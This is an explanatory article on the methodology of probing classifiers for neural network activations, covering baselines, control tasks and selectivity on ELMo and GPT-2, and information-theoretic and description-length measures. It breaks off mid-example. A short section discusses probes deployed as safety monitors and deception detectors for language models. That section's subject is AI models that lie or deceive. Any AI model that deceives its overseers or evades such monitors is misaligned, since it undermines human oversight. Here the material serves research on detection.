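# Minimum reporting standards for probing experiments

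## What a probe measures and what its accuracy leaves open

Researchers use probing experiments to find out what information a neural network carries in its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. They record the activations for many inputs and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each input from its activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request asks for help with hacking. If the probe predicts well on inputs not used in its training, researchers conclude that the activations hold information about the property.

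Probing comes largely from research on language. Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next few years, other groups applied the method to translation systems, sentence encoders and image models. They wanted to understand what happens inside these opaque systems. A translation score, for example, measures how well a network translates, but not whether it encodes tense. Belinkov (2021) surveyed this work in *Probing Classifiers* and found that researchers drew quite different conclusions from a good probe score. Some took it to mean that the representations were high-quality, others that the information was easy to extract, and others that it revealed how the network performs its task. They often didn't define these terms.

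### From a trained network to a score

Most probing experiments go through the same steps.

1. Choose a trained network and freeze it. Its weights stay fixed from here on, so nothing that the probe learns can flow back into the network.
2. Choose a layer, run inputs through the network and save the vector of activations at that layer. This vector is the *representation* of the input. A language model produces one for each token, a token being one occurrence of a word in a text. (The distinct word is a *word type*: "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types.) For a property of a whole text, researchers often average over the tokens or take the last one.
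3. Label the inputs with the property of interest. The labelled inputs form the probing dataset.
4. Set part of that dataset aside.
5. Train the probe on the rest, adjusting only the probe's own weights.
6. Score the probe on the part set aside, usually by accuracy, the share of examples it gets right.

The most common probe is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as

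ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the representation, W a matrix of learned weights and b a learned offset. For classification, g is usually the softmax function, which turns one raw score per label into probabilities. A probe that sorts words into 45 parts of speech from a layer of 768 units has 45 × 768 weights and 45 offsets, or 34,605 numbers to learn. That is tiny beside the network but enough to learn a good deal. For a yes-or-no property the matrix shrinks to a single direction w, and the probe answers yes when w·h + b exceeds a threshold. It can therefore succeed only if a flat boundary roughly separates the two classes. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more non-linear layers in between and can draw curved boundaries. It will find more, and it is harder to say what its success means.

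Belinkov's notation makes plain how much goes into the final score. The original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, and it learned to do so from an original dataset Dₒ. Its representation of x at layer l is fₗ(x). The probe g maps fₗ(x) to the property z and learns from the probing dataset Dₚ. The result of the experiment is then

PERF(g, f, Dₒ, Dₚ)

with four arguments. Researchers tend to talk as though it had one ("layer 8 encodes part of speech"), but a different kind of probe, a model trained on other text or a fresh set of labelled sentences can each move the number.

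John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) makes a similar point, starting from the researcher's hunch. That hunch is usually broad, such as that the network has learned to represent part of speech because doing so helps it predict words. No probe tests that directly. A probe can test whether a specific family of functions, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, predicts the property on held-out examples better from the representation than from a baseline representation. The word *decodable* is shorthand for this narrower claim that a stated kind of probe predicts a property above a stated baseline.

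### Is 87.8 a high score?

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probing performance of 87.8 is high or low, which is impossible to tell from the number alone.

The simplest point of comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label. If 85% of the examples carry the same label, a probe accuracy of 87.8% is only 2.8 points above that baseline. The upper bound, sometimes called a skyline, can be the accuracy of human annotators, the best published result, or the accuracy of a dedicated model trained on the raw input instead of frozen representations. If the dedicated model reaches 97%, the probe has closed less than a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound. If there are instead two equally common labels and human annotators reach only 90%, the same 87.8% closes nearly all of the gap. Belinkov advises researchers to set both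 bounds.

When one label is rare, many researchers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Constant guessing gets 0.5 no matter how imbalanced the labels are, so AUROC solves the majority-class problem, but not the problems that follow.

### Four other ways to get a high score

If a probe scores well above the majority baseline, one explanation is that the network learned to represent the property during its own training. At least four others fit the same score, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

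**The probe learned the task itself.** A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn distinctions that the network never drew. If a representation preserves the whole sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything that could be worked out from the sentence. Hewitt's post compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which nobody would take to mean that the camera had learned to recognise objects. The post also gives a toy example in which a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but a network sorts its words into only two groups, with R and S together. If the representation also reveals which word is which, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. It will then score well on a distinction that is absent from the network's own grouping.

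A *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019 for word-level properties, tests how well a probe can memorise. It gives each word type one random label, which all the word's tokens share. No network can have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply this idea to properties of whole sentences, which seldom recur. For those properties, a researcher can use a *shuffled-label control*, which permutes the labels across individual examples and retrains the probe. People often confuse the two controls, but they detect different faults. In a control task, the same words reappear in the held-out text with the same labels, so memorising them raises accuracy. After a shuffle, nothing carries over from training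 to test, so a score well above chance points to a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the best of thirty layers by looking at the test set.

**The input or the architecture already makes the property readable.** A network with random weights still tends to send "dog" and "run" to different vectors, and a probe can learn from its labels that one vector goes with nouns and the other with verbs. To check for this, the researcher trains the same probe on the same architecture with randomly initialised weights, the *untrained-model baseline*, and compares its accuracy with the accuracy on the trained model. Several studies in Belinkov's survey found that even random features hold a lot of decodable information. A variant, the *partly randomised model*, usually keeps the trained word embeddings and randomises everything above them, so the comparison measures only what the upper layers add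 to the embeddings.

Hewitt's post argues that one of these controls can't replace the other, because the random network puts the score in context but doesn't directly show how much the probe can do by itself.

**The dataset contains a shortcut.** The probing dataset is a finite sample in which other features correlate with the property. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probed models that take both images and text. One probe was supposed to report the colour of node A in a diagram. On some patches of the image it did so perfectly by reading the colour of the patch, without detecting whether the patch contained node A. To fix this, the researchers added diagrams with no node A to the training data, with "not applicable" as the correct answer.

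Neither kind of random label would have exposed this shortcut, because randomising the labels removes their correlation with the shortcut as well as with the property. A *surface baseline*, a classifier that sees simple features of the input but no activations, can expose it. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes language models for the capabilities that a query calls for, uses three text-only classifiers, based on word counts (a "bag of words"), short word sequences, and sentence embeddings from a separate text encoder. If such a classifier matches the probe, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the activations contributed anything. If the probe does better, a stronger text-only classifier might still match it. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore asks for the strongest classifier that one can build from the surface differences, in addition to a random-label task. This baseline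 matters there because the paper tries to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, which means comparing two sets of questions that may also differ in style.

The other comparison is *transfer*, or how well a probe performs on a dataset it wasn't trained on. The suspected shortcut should not work on the second dataset, because otherwise a probe that relies on it could still score well. For probes of moral content, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three ways to ensure this: hold out every example built on a given word, such as "betray"; paraphrase the test examples; or swap words so that the surface cue suggests the wrong label.

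**The result may be due to chance.** An accuracy of 87.8% on 500 examples means 439 right answers, and sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 85% to 91%. This is weak evidence that the probe beats a majority baseline of 85%. Results can also vary with the *probe seed*, which fixes the probe's initial weights, the data split or the sampling, and the *model seed*, which fixes the training run of the network under study. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report high variance between probes that differ only in initialisation, particularly non-linear ones. They use this variance by training many probes and selecting good ones, which is sensible for building a detector if the selection uses separate validation data. A study that aims to describe a representation should instead report the average and spread across seeds. Consistent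 results across seeds still don't rule out a shortcut, since a probe can rely on the same shortcut every time.

### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

A result can hold up under all of these comparisons and still give no information about how the network behaves. The researcher trains the probe after the network, for a different task, and scores it without using the network's output. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers may ignore. To find out whether the network depends on a property, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the representation and checking whether the output changes. An unchanged output does not prove that the information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

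A low score from a linear probe shows only that this probe, trained on this much data, could not decode the property at this layer. The property may still be present in a form that needs a nonlinear boundary, or in another layer.

### When the probe is a detector

These questions have become more pressing because AI companies now want to use probes for safety. A probe adds little computation to a deployed language model, since the model already computes the activations that the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Anthropic's researchers also worked with probes for the jailbreak defences in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

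Barez and colleagues list the evaluation of alignment or safety among the inappropriate uses of probing, but they also defend probes as detectors of hidden dangerous behaviour. These positions are compatible because a detector needs the information to be present, and it matters much less whether the network uses it. The detector must still have found the right information, so shortcuts are a greater concern here than in a study of grammar. For example, requests for help with a cyberattack look very much like requests from security professionals. A probe that had learned to spot security vocabulary would score well on a dataset of attacks and cooking questions, but would then flag the professionals too. Kramár and colleagues include such near misses in their data and test on kinds of input that differ from the training set, because they found that probes trained on short prompts generalise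 badly to long ones.

It is hard even to say what information a deception probe should detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, which differ mainly in their training data. Some are called deception probes although they are effectively trained to detect lies. But a model that plays a character with false beliefs can say false things without deceiving anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easy case for a deception probe as one where some set of internal features is reliably active whenever the model lies or deceives. High accuracy on a single dataset cannot establish that such features exist. If every false statement in the dataset is also a deception, a probe for falsehood and a probe for deception will get the same score.

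## Part-of-speech probes on ELMo with random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested their control task on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations many researchers used as word representations. ELMo turns the spelling of each word into a vector that is the same in every sentence. Two layers of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, then adapt that vector to the context. Several groups had already found that probes predict part of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, which seemed to mean that the first layer represents part of speech better.

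Most English words keep the same part of speech wherever they occur, so a probe that can recognise a word can usually label it correctly by memorising its tag.

### Building the control task

The real task uses the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. To turn it into a control task:

1. List every word type v in the corpus.
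2. For each type, draw one tag C(v) at random, independently of all the others. Hewitt and Liang draw from the real distribution of tags over tokens, so a tag that covers 13% of tokens has a 13% chance of going to any given type.
3. Relabel every token with the tag of its type, in the training text and the evaluation text alike.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels.

In symbols, a sentence x₁, …, x_T gets the labels

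f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

If the draw makes "dog" a preposition, then every "dog" in the corpus is a preposition. Context doesn't help predict the label, and neither does spelling, because "dogs" has its own draw. Drawing from the real tag distribution keeps the two tasks comparable, since otherwise guessing the most common tag might be much more accurate on one of them. Hewitt and Liang add that the exact distribution isn't crucial.

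To do well, the probe has to work out from the vector which word it is looking at and then recall that word's label. This puts a ceiling on its score. If 97% of the evaluation tokens belong to types that also occur in the training text, a perfect memoriser gets those 97% right and can only guess on the other 3%. The real task has no such ceiling, because context and word endings reveal a lot about an unfamiliar word. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how much vocabulary the two texts share. (That a plain lookup table is the best possible solution is also the start of an objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020).)

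Hewitt and Liang built a second control task, for dependency edges. In a dependency tree, each word points to its head, the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" points to "dog" and "dog" points to "barked". The probe has to pick the head's position in the sentence. For the control task, each word type gets one of three rules with equal probability: always point to the word itself, to the first word, or to the last word. Random position numbers wouldn't work as labels because sentences differ in length.

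### How much the probes could memorise

Most of the experiments use ELMo's first layer. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with MLPs that have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores word j as the head of word i by h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a matrix of learned weights. They also tried five ways of limiting a probe's capacity (their text counts six but describes five): a smaller hidden layer or a lower-rank weight matrix, dropout, fewer training sentences, weight decay, and stopping the training early. These are the main results for part of speech, in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points:

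| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One-layer MLP | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One-layer MLP | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One-layer MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the MLP have almost the same accuracy on the real task. On the control task, the MLP predicts 92.8% of the labels correctly, even though they were assigned to word types at random. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech, because the MLP might have reached most of that accuracy by memorizing a label for each word.

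The control task measures what a probe can memorise, so it doesn't show that the probe memorised its part-of-speech labels. A probe that could memorise the label for "dog" may still have used a general noun feature because that was easier to learn. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove memorisation, although high selectivity makes it less plausible. The linear probe can also memorise, since it gets 71.2% on random labels. A small number of frequent words make up much of any text, so a probe can score well after memorising a modest part of the vocabulary.

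Cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. The smaller probe has to represent each word with ten numbers, which are enough for predicting parts of speech but too few for thousands of unrelated labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probes then in common use, with hundreds of hidden units, were far larger than the task required.

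Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so the probe can't lean too heavily on any of them. For the part-of-speech MLPs it was useless: selectivity went from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. The likely reason is that researchers use dropout against overfitting, meaning a probe that does well on its training data and badly on held-out data. But in a control task memorising is exactly what generalises to the held-out text, and the MLP's control accuracy even went up slightly with dropout. Simpler probes did benefit, above all the bilinear one, whose selectivity on dependency edges rose from 6.6 to 16.7. (The running text gives 16.7 as the default figure, but the results table puts it in the dropout row.)

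Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang expected this because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. But part of the gain must come from a lower ceiling on accuracy with the random labels. Many words in the evaluation text don't appear in a training set of only 400 sentences, so the probe can only guess their labels, however much it can memorize.

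On dependency edges, the default one-layer MLP scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. The bilinear probe scored 89.0% on real grammar and 82.4% on the control task. These selectivities aren't comparable with those for part of speech, because memorizing one of three rules per word is easier than memorizing one of 45 tags. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the most selective one, the bilinear probe, was less accurate than the two-layer MLP (91.0% to 92.8%). They take this to mean that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and accept that a researcher may sometimes want the MLP for that reason.

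Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part of speech and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the corpus labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects "proper noun" and "ends in -s" separately and combines them itself, in which case the distinction would come from the probe rather than from ELMo. They didn't test this further.

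### Two rankings of the same layers

Hewitt and Liang added an untrained BiLSTM to the comparison between layers. Its weights are random but it receives ELMo's trained word vectors, so the model is only partly randomised. If a probe can recognise a word from those vectors, it can probably still do so after a random network has mixed in some context. The table covers the default probes. Its control accuracies for the untrained BiLSTM and layer 2 are the accuracy on the real task minus the published selectivity.

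| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is most accurate on layer 1, followed by layer 2 and then the untrained network, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2 than on layer 1. The MLP's accuracy is 0.1 points lower on layer 2 than on the untrained network, so accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 contributes nothing. Zhang and Bowman reported a similar near-tie in 2018.

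Hewitt and Liang attribute the reversal to word identity. Knowing a word helps a great deal in guessing its part of speech, and a probe can identify words more easily from layer 1 because that layer is closer to the original word vectors. Layer 1's lead of 0.6 points might therefore come from better access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. By the same reasoning, a probe on layer 2 gets less help from word identity than a probe on the untrained BiLSTM, so to match that probe's accuracy it must be using something that ELMo learned about context.

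Layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 entirely because accuracy on the control task falls by 6.0 points. Real accuracy also falls, by 0.6. A layer can become more selective just by encoding word identity less well, without representing parts of speech any better. So the selectivity ranking makes the accuracy ranking hard to interpret but can't replace it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* claims only that the result reopens the question of which layer is better, not that it confirms the word-identity explanation. The argument that layer 2 beats the untrained network has a similar weakness, because the MLP still gets 88.2% of random labels right on layer 2, so word identity remains available to it for most tokens.

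Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe and both tasks, but on the dependency task their bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. They also don't report the spread across repeated runs. The paper gives the dependency accuracy of the bilinear probe with default settings on layer 1 twice, once as 89.0% and once as 89.7%. If that difference comes from retraining, it is at least as large as the 0.6 points that separate the layers on part of speech. The part-of-speech figures for layer 1 are the same in both places, and retraining noise of this size couldn't produce the gap of more than 20 points between the linear probe and the MLP on the control task.

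Accuracy and selectivity also diverge in newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for inflection, such as whether a word is plural or in the past tense, and gave each word form a random class as a control. In BERT-Base, a 12-layer model from 2018, the linear probe's accuracy peaks at 97.7% halfway up the layers and drops to 95.1% at the top. Selectivity rises throughout, from 34.8 to 60.9 points, because control accuracy falls from 58.6% to 34.2%. In Gemma-2-2B, however, selectivity is highest in the middle layers. Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs on average, though Qwen2.5-1.5B was an exception for English inflection.

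Li and Subramani also probed for the lexeme, the base word behind a form, such as "walk" behind "walked". Accuracy was high in the early layers but selectivity was close to zero, and they attributed the accuracy to surface correlations. But a word form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control task, is mostly a lookup from words to labels. A probe could hardly be selective on it, whatever the network had learned. Control tasks are much less informative for word identity than for properties that go beyond it.

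### Control accuracy on a randomised GPT-2

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, got two contradictory results and then tested whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. It might seem to, because no network can have learned the random labels in advance.

They were comparing ordinary probes with a method of their own that has no separate classifier. They froze GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, put a string of learned vectors in front of each input, and had the model predict the label as its next token. The learned vectors, 200 of them for part of speech, are the only part that training changes. Li and colleagues ran this method, an MLP probe and a logistic regression (a linear probe) on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset. Accuracies are in per cent:

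| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the random network, prompting scores 13.1% on part-of-speech tagging, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. By this test, it is the method least able to learn the task by itself. But it has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression.

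Li and colleagues reasoned that if control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should stay the same when the network changes. It fell for all three methods when they switched to the random network, and for prompting it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. The representation contains the word's identity but not its random label, and the identity is much easier to extract from some representations than from others. In prompting, the learned vectors also act through all of GPT-2's layers, so a trained network may help memorise the labels too.

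This rules out using selectivity to rank probing methods as if it measured only how much they can learn by themselves. It weakens the comparison of ELMo's layers less, because that comparison relies on control accuracy changing with the representation. However, random weights made words easier to memorise from ELMo and harder to memorise from GPT-2. One possible reason is that the untrained BiLSTM kept its trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, including its word vectors. They also trained each method for only one pass over the data, and longer training might have let the probes memorise more from the random network.

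### Later versions of the control

Other researchers have adapted the construction to new kinds of label. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) handles words with several grammatical features at once by giving each word type a random list of features. Each feature's chance of being on the list matches its frequency in the training data, so a feature carried by 4% of tokens has a 4% chance. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control for six languages, including Swahili and isiXhosa, and found positive selectivity in every layer for every language except Igbo. They abandoned the control for named entities because a name can span several words and it isn't obvious which unit should get the random label. They used randomly reset models for comparison instead.

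Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, used the control to check their probe before relying on it. Their MLP probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 96% on part of speech and 63% on random labels, and they accepted the 33-point selectivity as in line with earlier probes. But nobody has established a minimum acceptable selectivity, and selectivity depends on the tag set, the shared vocabulary and, as Li and colleagues showed, the network. Starace and colleagues used 17 tags and Hewitt and Liang used 45, so the same selectivity would mean different things in the two studies.

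Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, moved further from the original. They ranked the attention heads of BERT and RoBERTa, the components that pass information between words, by how well each one tracks a grammatical relation such as verb and subject. Some heads score well just by linking words that often occur together, so Ma and colleagues made two sets of false examples to catch them. In random word substitution, they change the form of one word, such as "introduced" to "introduction", which makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps the familiar word pair. In random label matching, they pair a word with an unrelated one from the same sentence and label the pair as if it had the relation. Heads that respond to the false examples move down the ranking. With both controls, the top-ranked heads wrongly detected a relation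 less often, by about 12 percentage points in each model. They also did better on real relations between words that rarely occur together, by 9.2 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa.

Some recent work uses the term "control task" without assigning labels by word type. Barez and colleagues define it as random labels on inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes models that take images and text, assigns each benchmark question a random answer letter and cites Hewitt and Liang for the method. No question appears in both the training and held-out sets, so the comparison is in effect a shuffled-label control.

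An experiment can also prevent memorisation instead of measuring it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes for how often a given letter occurs in a word, and its training and test data share no word types. Memorising words therefore doesn't help the probe at test time, so the researchers see no need for a control task. Such a split is harder to arrange for part of speech, because words like "the" and "of" make up a large share of any text, and each would have to be removed from either the training or the test data.

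## Information, code length and the dispute over control tasks

Hewitt and Liang in effect advise choosing, among the probes that do well on the real task, one that is bad at memorising. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues object to this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, because anyone who learns a language memorises a great deal, including thousands of words. The control task is also unlike language because it gives every word exactly one label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table solves the control task best, so a researcher who tunes a probe for selectivity is looking for a poor lookup table and may lose accuracy on the real task as a result.

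Pimentel and colleagues also think that weaker probes give a worse picture of the representation. Hewitt and Liang had blamed the MLP's size for its mistakes on words like "Systems". Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so the linear probe must mislead more often. This argument is weak for part of speech, where the two probes were 0.1 points apart. Pimentel and colleagues still want controls, but they would alter the representation rather than the labels.

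### Probing as an estimate of information

Their case rests on a definition. Let T be the label of a random token and R its representation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone the label if they know only how common each label is. For their English part-of-speech data, with 16 tags, it is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the number of bits still needed if that person also has R and makes the best possible use of it. The difference is the mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues take to be what probing tries to measure:

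I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe q gives an estimate, its cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the right label:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the number of bits wasted because the probe's probabilities q differ from the true ones p. It is never negative, so a probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe overestimates it less. The English probe on BERT reached 0.23 bits, so the representation contains at least 3.38 bits of information, apart from sampling error. On this view, the objection that a probe "learned the task" makes no sense, since no probe can predict T better than R allows. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train,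 however large.

The next step uses the data-processing inequality, by which no function c can add information to its input:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so they can't hold more information about the label than S does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two tokens in different sentences or positions get exactly the same vector. Each vector therefore identifies its sentence and holds at least as much information about the label as S does, so I(T; S) = I(T; R). A researcher can therefore know before running any experiment that BERT's representation holds exactly as much information about part of speech as the plain text.

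They defended the assumption by pointing out that there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the kind of language model that reads text from left to right. Under mild conditions, different prompts give different last-token vectors with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. In a check on 100,000 prompts, with about 5 billion pairs per comparison, they found no two that matched. (A token's vector in such a model depends only on the text up to that token, so it can't identify the rest of the sentence.)

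In the untrained-model baseline, if the trained network and its untrained copy both preserve the whole prompt, they hold the same amount of information about any property of it, so a difference between their probe scores must come from something else.

Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 20-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error. Their algorithm runs candidate tokens through the network one at a time and keeps the one that reproduces the recorded vector. It needs a copy of the network and the vectors for every position. They conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because information is missing. But a small classifier, or the network's own later layers, may be unable to use information that takes such a procedure to recover.

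### Control functions and the gain

To put a score in context, Pimentel and colleagues compare the representation with a simplified version of it, c(R). Their *control functions* remove the context in two steps: they map a token's vector to its word type and then look up a fixed vector for that type. One version looks up fastText embeddings, which a separate model learned from text and which are built from parts of words. The other gives each word type an arbitrary vector of its own (a "one-hot" code). The score is the *gain*:

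G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

To estimate the gain, the researcher trains one probe on R and another on c(R), then subtracts the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different settings for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. For English part of speech, the cross-entropy was 0.39 bits with fastText as c(R) and 0.23 bits with BERT as R, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the label entropy.

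By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative, but several of the estimates were. Multilingual BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. On the labels of dependency relations, such as subject or object, it showed a gain in every language, but never more than about 12% of the entropy. The negative estimates arise because each probe falls short of its optimum by its own KL term, and this shortfall was larger for the probe on BERT than for the one on fastText.

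The gain also depends heavily on the control function. In Tamil, BERT's gain is −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors. The Tamil training set has only 6,329 tokens, and a one-hot vector is no help with a word the probe never saw in training, while fastText can still use the word's parts. A gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the control function.

### Do selectivity and gain agree?

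Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two camps. They rearrange the equation for the cross-entropy:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A probe can have a low loss because the representation holds a lot of information about the labels or because the probe fits the true probabilities well. Zhu and Rudzicz take this to vindicate Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the representation encodes and what the probe learned, but it does so only in part. A good fit can't push the loss below H(T | R), the entropy of the labels given the representation, so the probe can't add information that the representation lacks. But one representation can still beat another merely because the probe fits it better.

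They then express selectivity as a difference in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. As an estimate of I(T; R), it is off by

KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c) + constant

where the subscript c marks the control task. The error in the estimated gain has the same form, with c marking the control function. Each criterion is accurate to the extent that the probe fits the real problem and the control equally well.

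The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This holds for labels shuffled across individual examples, but not for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the vector identifies the word and the word determines the label. If the vector completely determines the control label, the whole control loss is fitting error. This fits Hewitt and Liang's aim of measuring how well the probe memorises, but it means the claimed equivalence does not hold.

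The experiment doesn't support the equivalence either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 hyperparameter settings and ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, so the two rankings were nearly unrelated. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov later summarised the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice, which these correlations don't support. Switching from accuracy to loss seems to change the ranking about as much as switching controls does. The broad rules of thumb did hold under both criteria: stopping training very early hurt the probes, a little weight decay helped,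 and the best probes on BERT had one small hidden layer of 40 to 80 units.

### Code length as a measure of ease

Pimentel and colleagues point out that with perfect probes, the gain would equal I(T; S | W), the information that the sentence adds to the word type W, which depends on English and not on BERT. BERT might contribute *ease of extraction*, by arranging the information so that a probe, or the network itself, can access it. They don't define this term and call on other researchers to do so. The number of layers in the probe can't define it, because an MLP with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function. Conceding that BERT may make information easier to extract weakens their case against small probes, because limits on the probe and its training data are part of what researchers are measuring when they want to know how easy extraction is.

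Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of ease. Imagine a sender who has the representations and their labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A trained probe would shorten the message, but the receiver doesn't have one, so the message has to cover the cost of the probe too. The *online code* does this without sending any weights:

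1. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure. They divide the n examples into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both sides train a probe on those labels. Since they use the same seed and procedure, they get identical probes.
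4. The sender encodes the next block with that probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1.
5. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the last block has gone through.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their representations)

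where i runs from 1 to S−1 and θᵢ stands for the weights learned from the first tᵢ examples. No one actually sends anything; the researcher adds up the probe's losses on each new block. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time.

As an invented example, take 1,000 tokens that are each a noun or a verb, and train the same kind of probe on two representations, A and B. After training on all 1,000 tokens, both probes score 95% on a separate test set. Along the way they cost the following:

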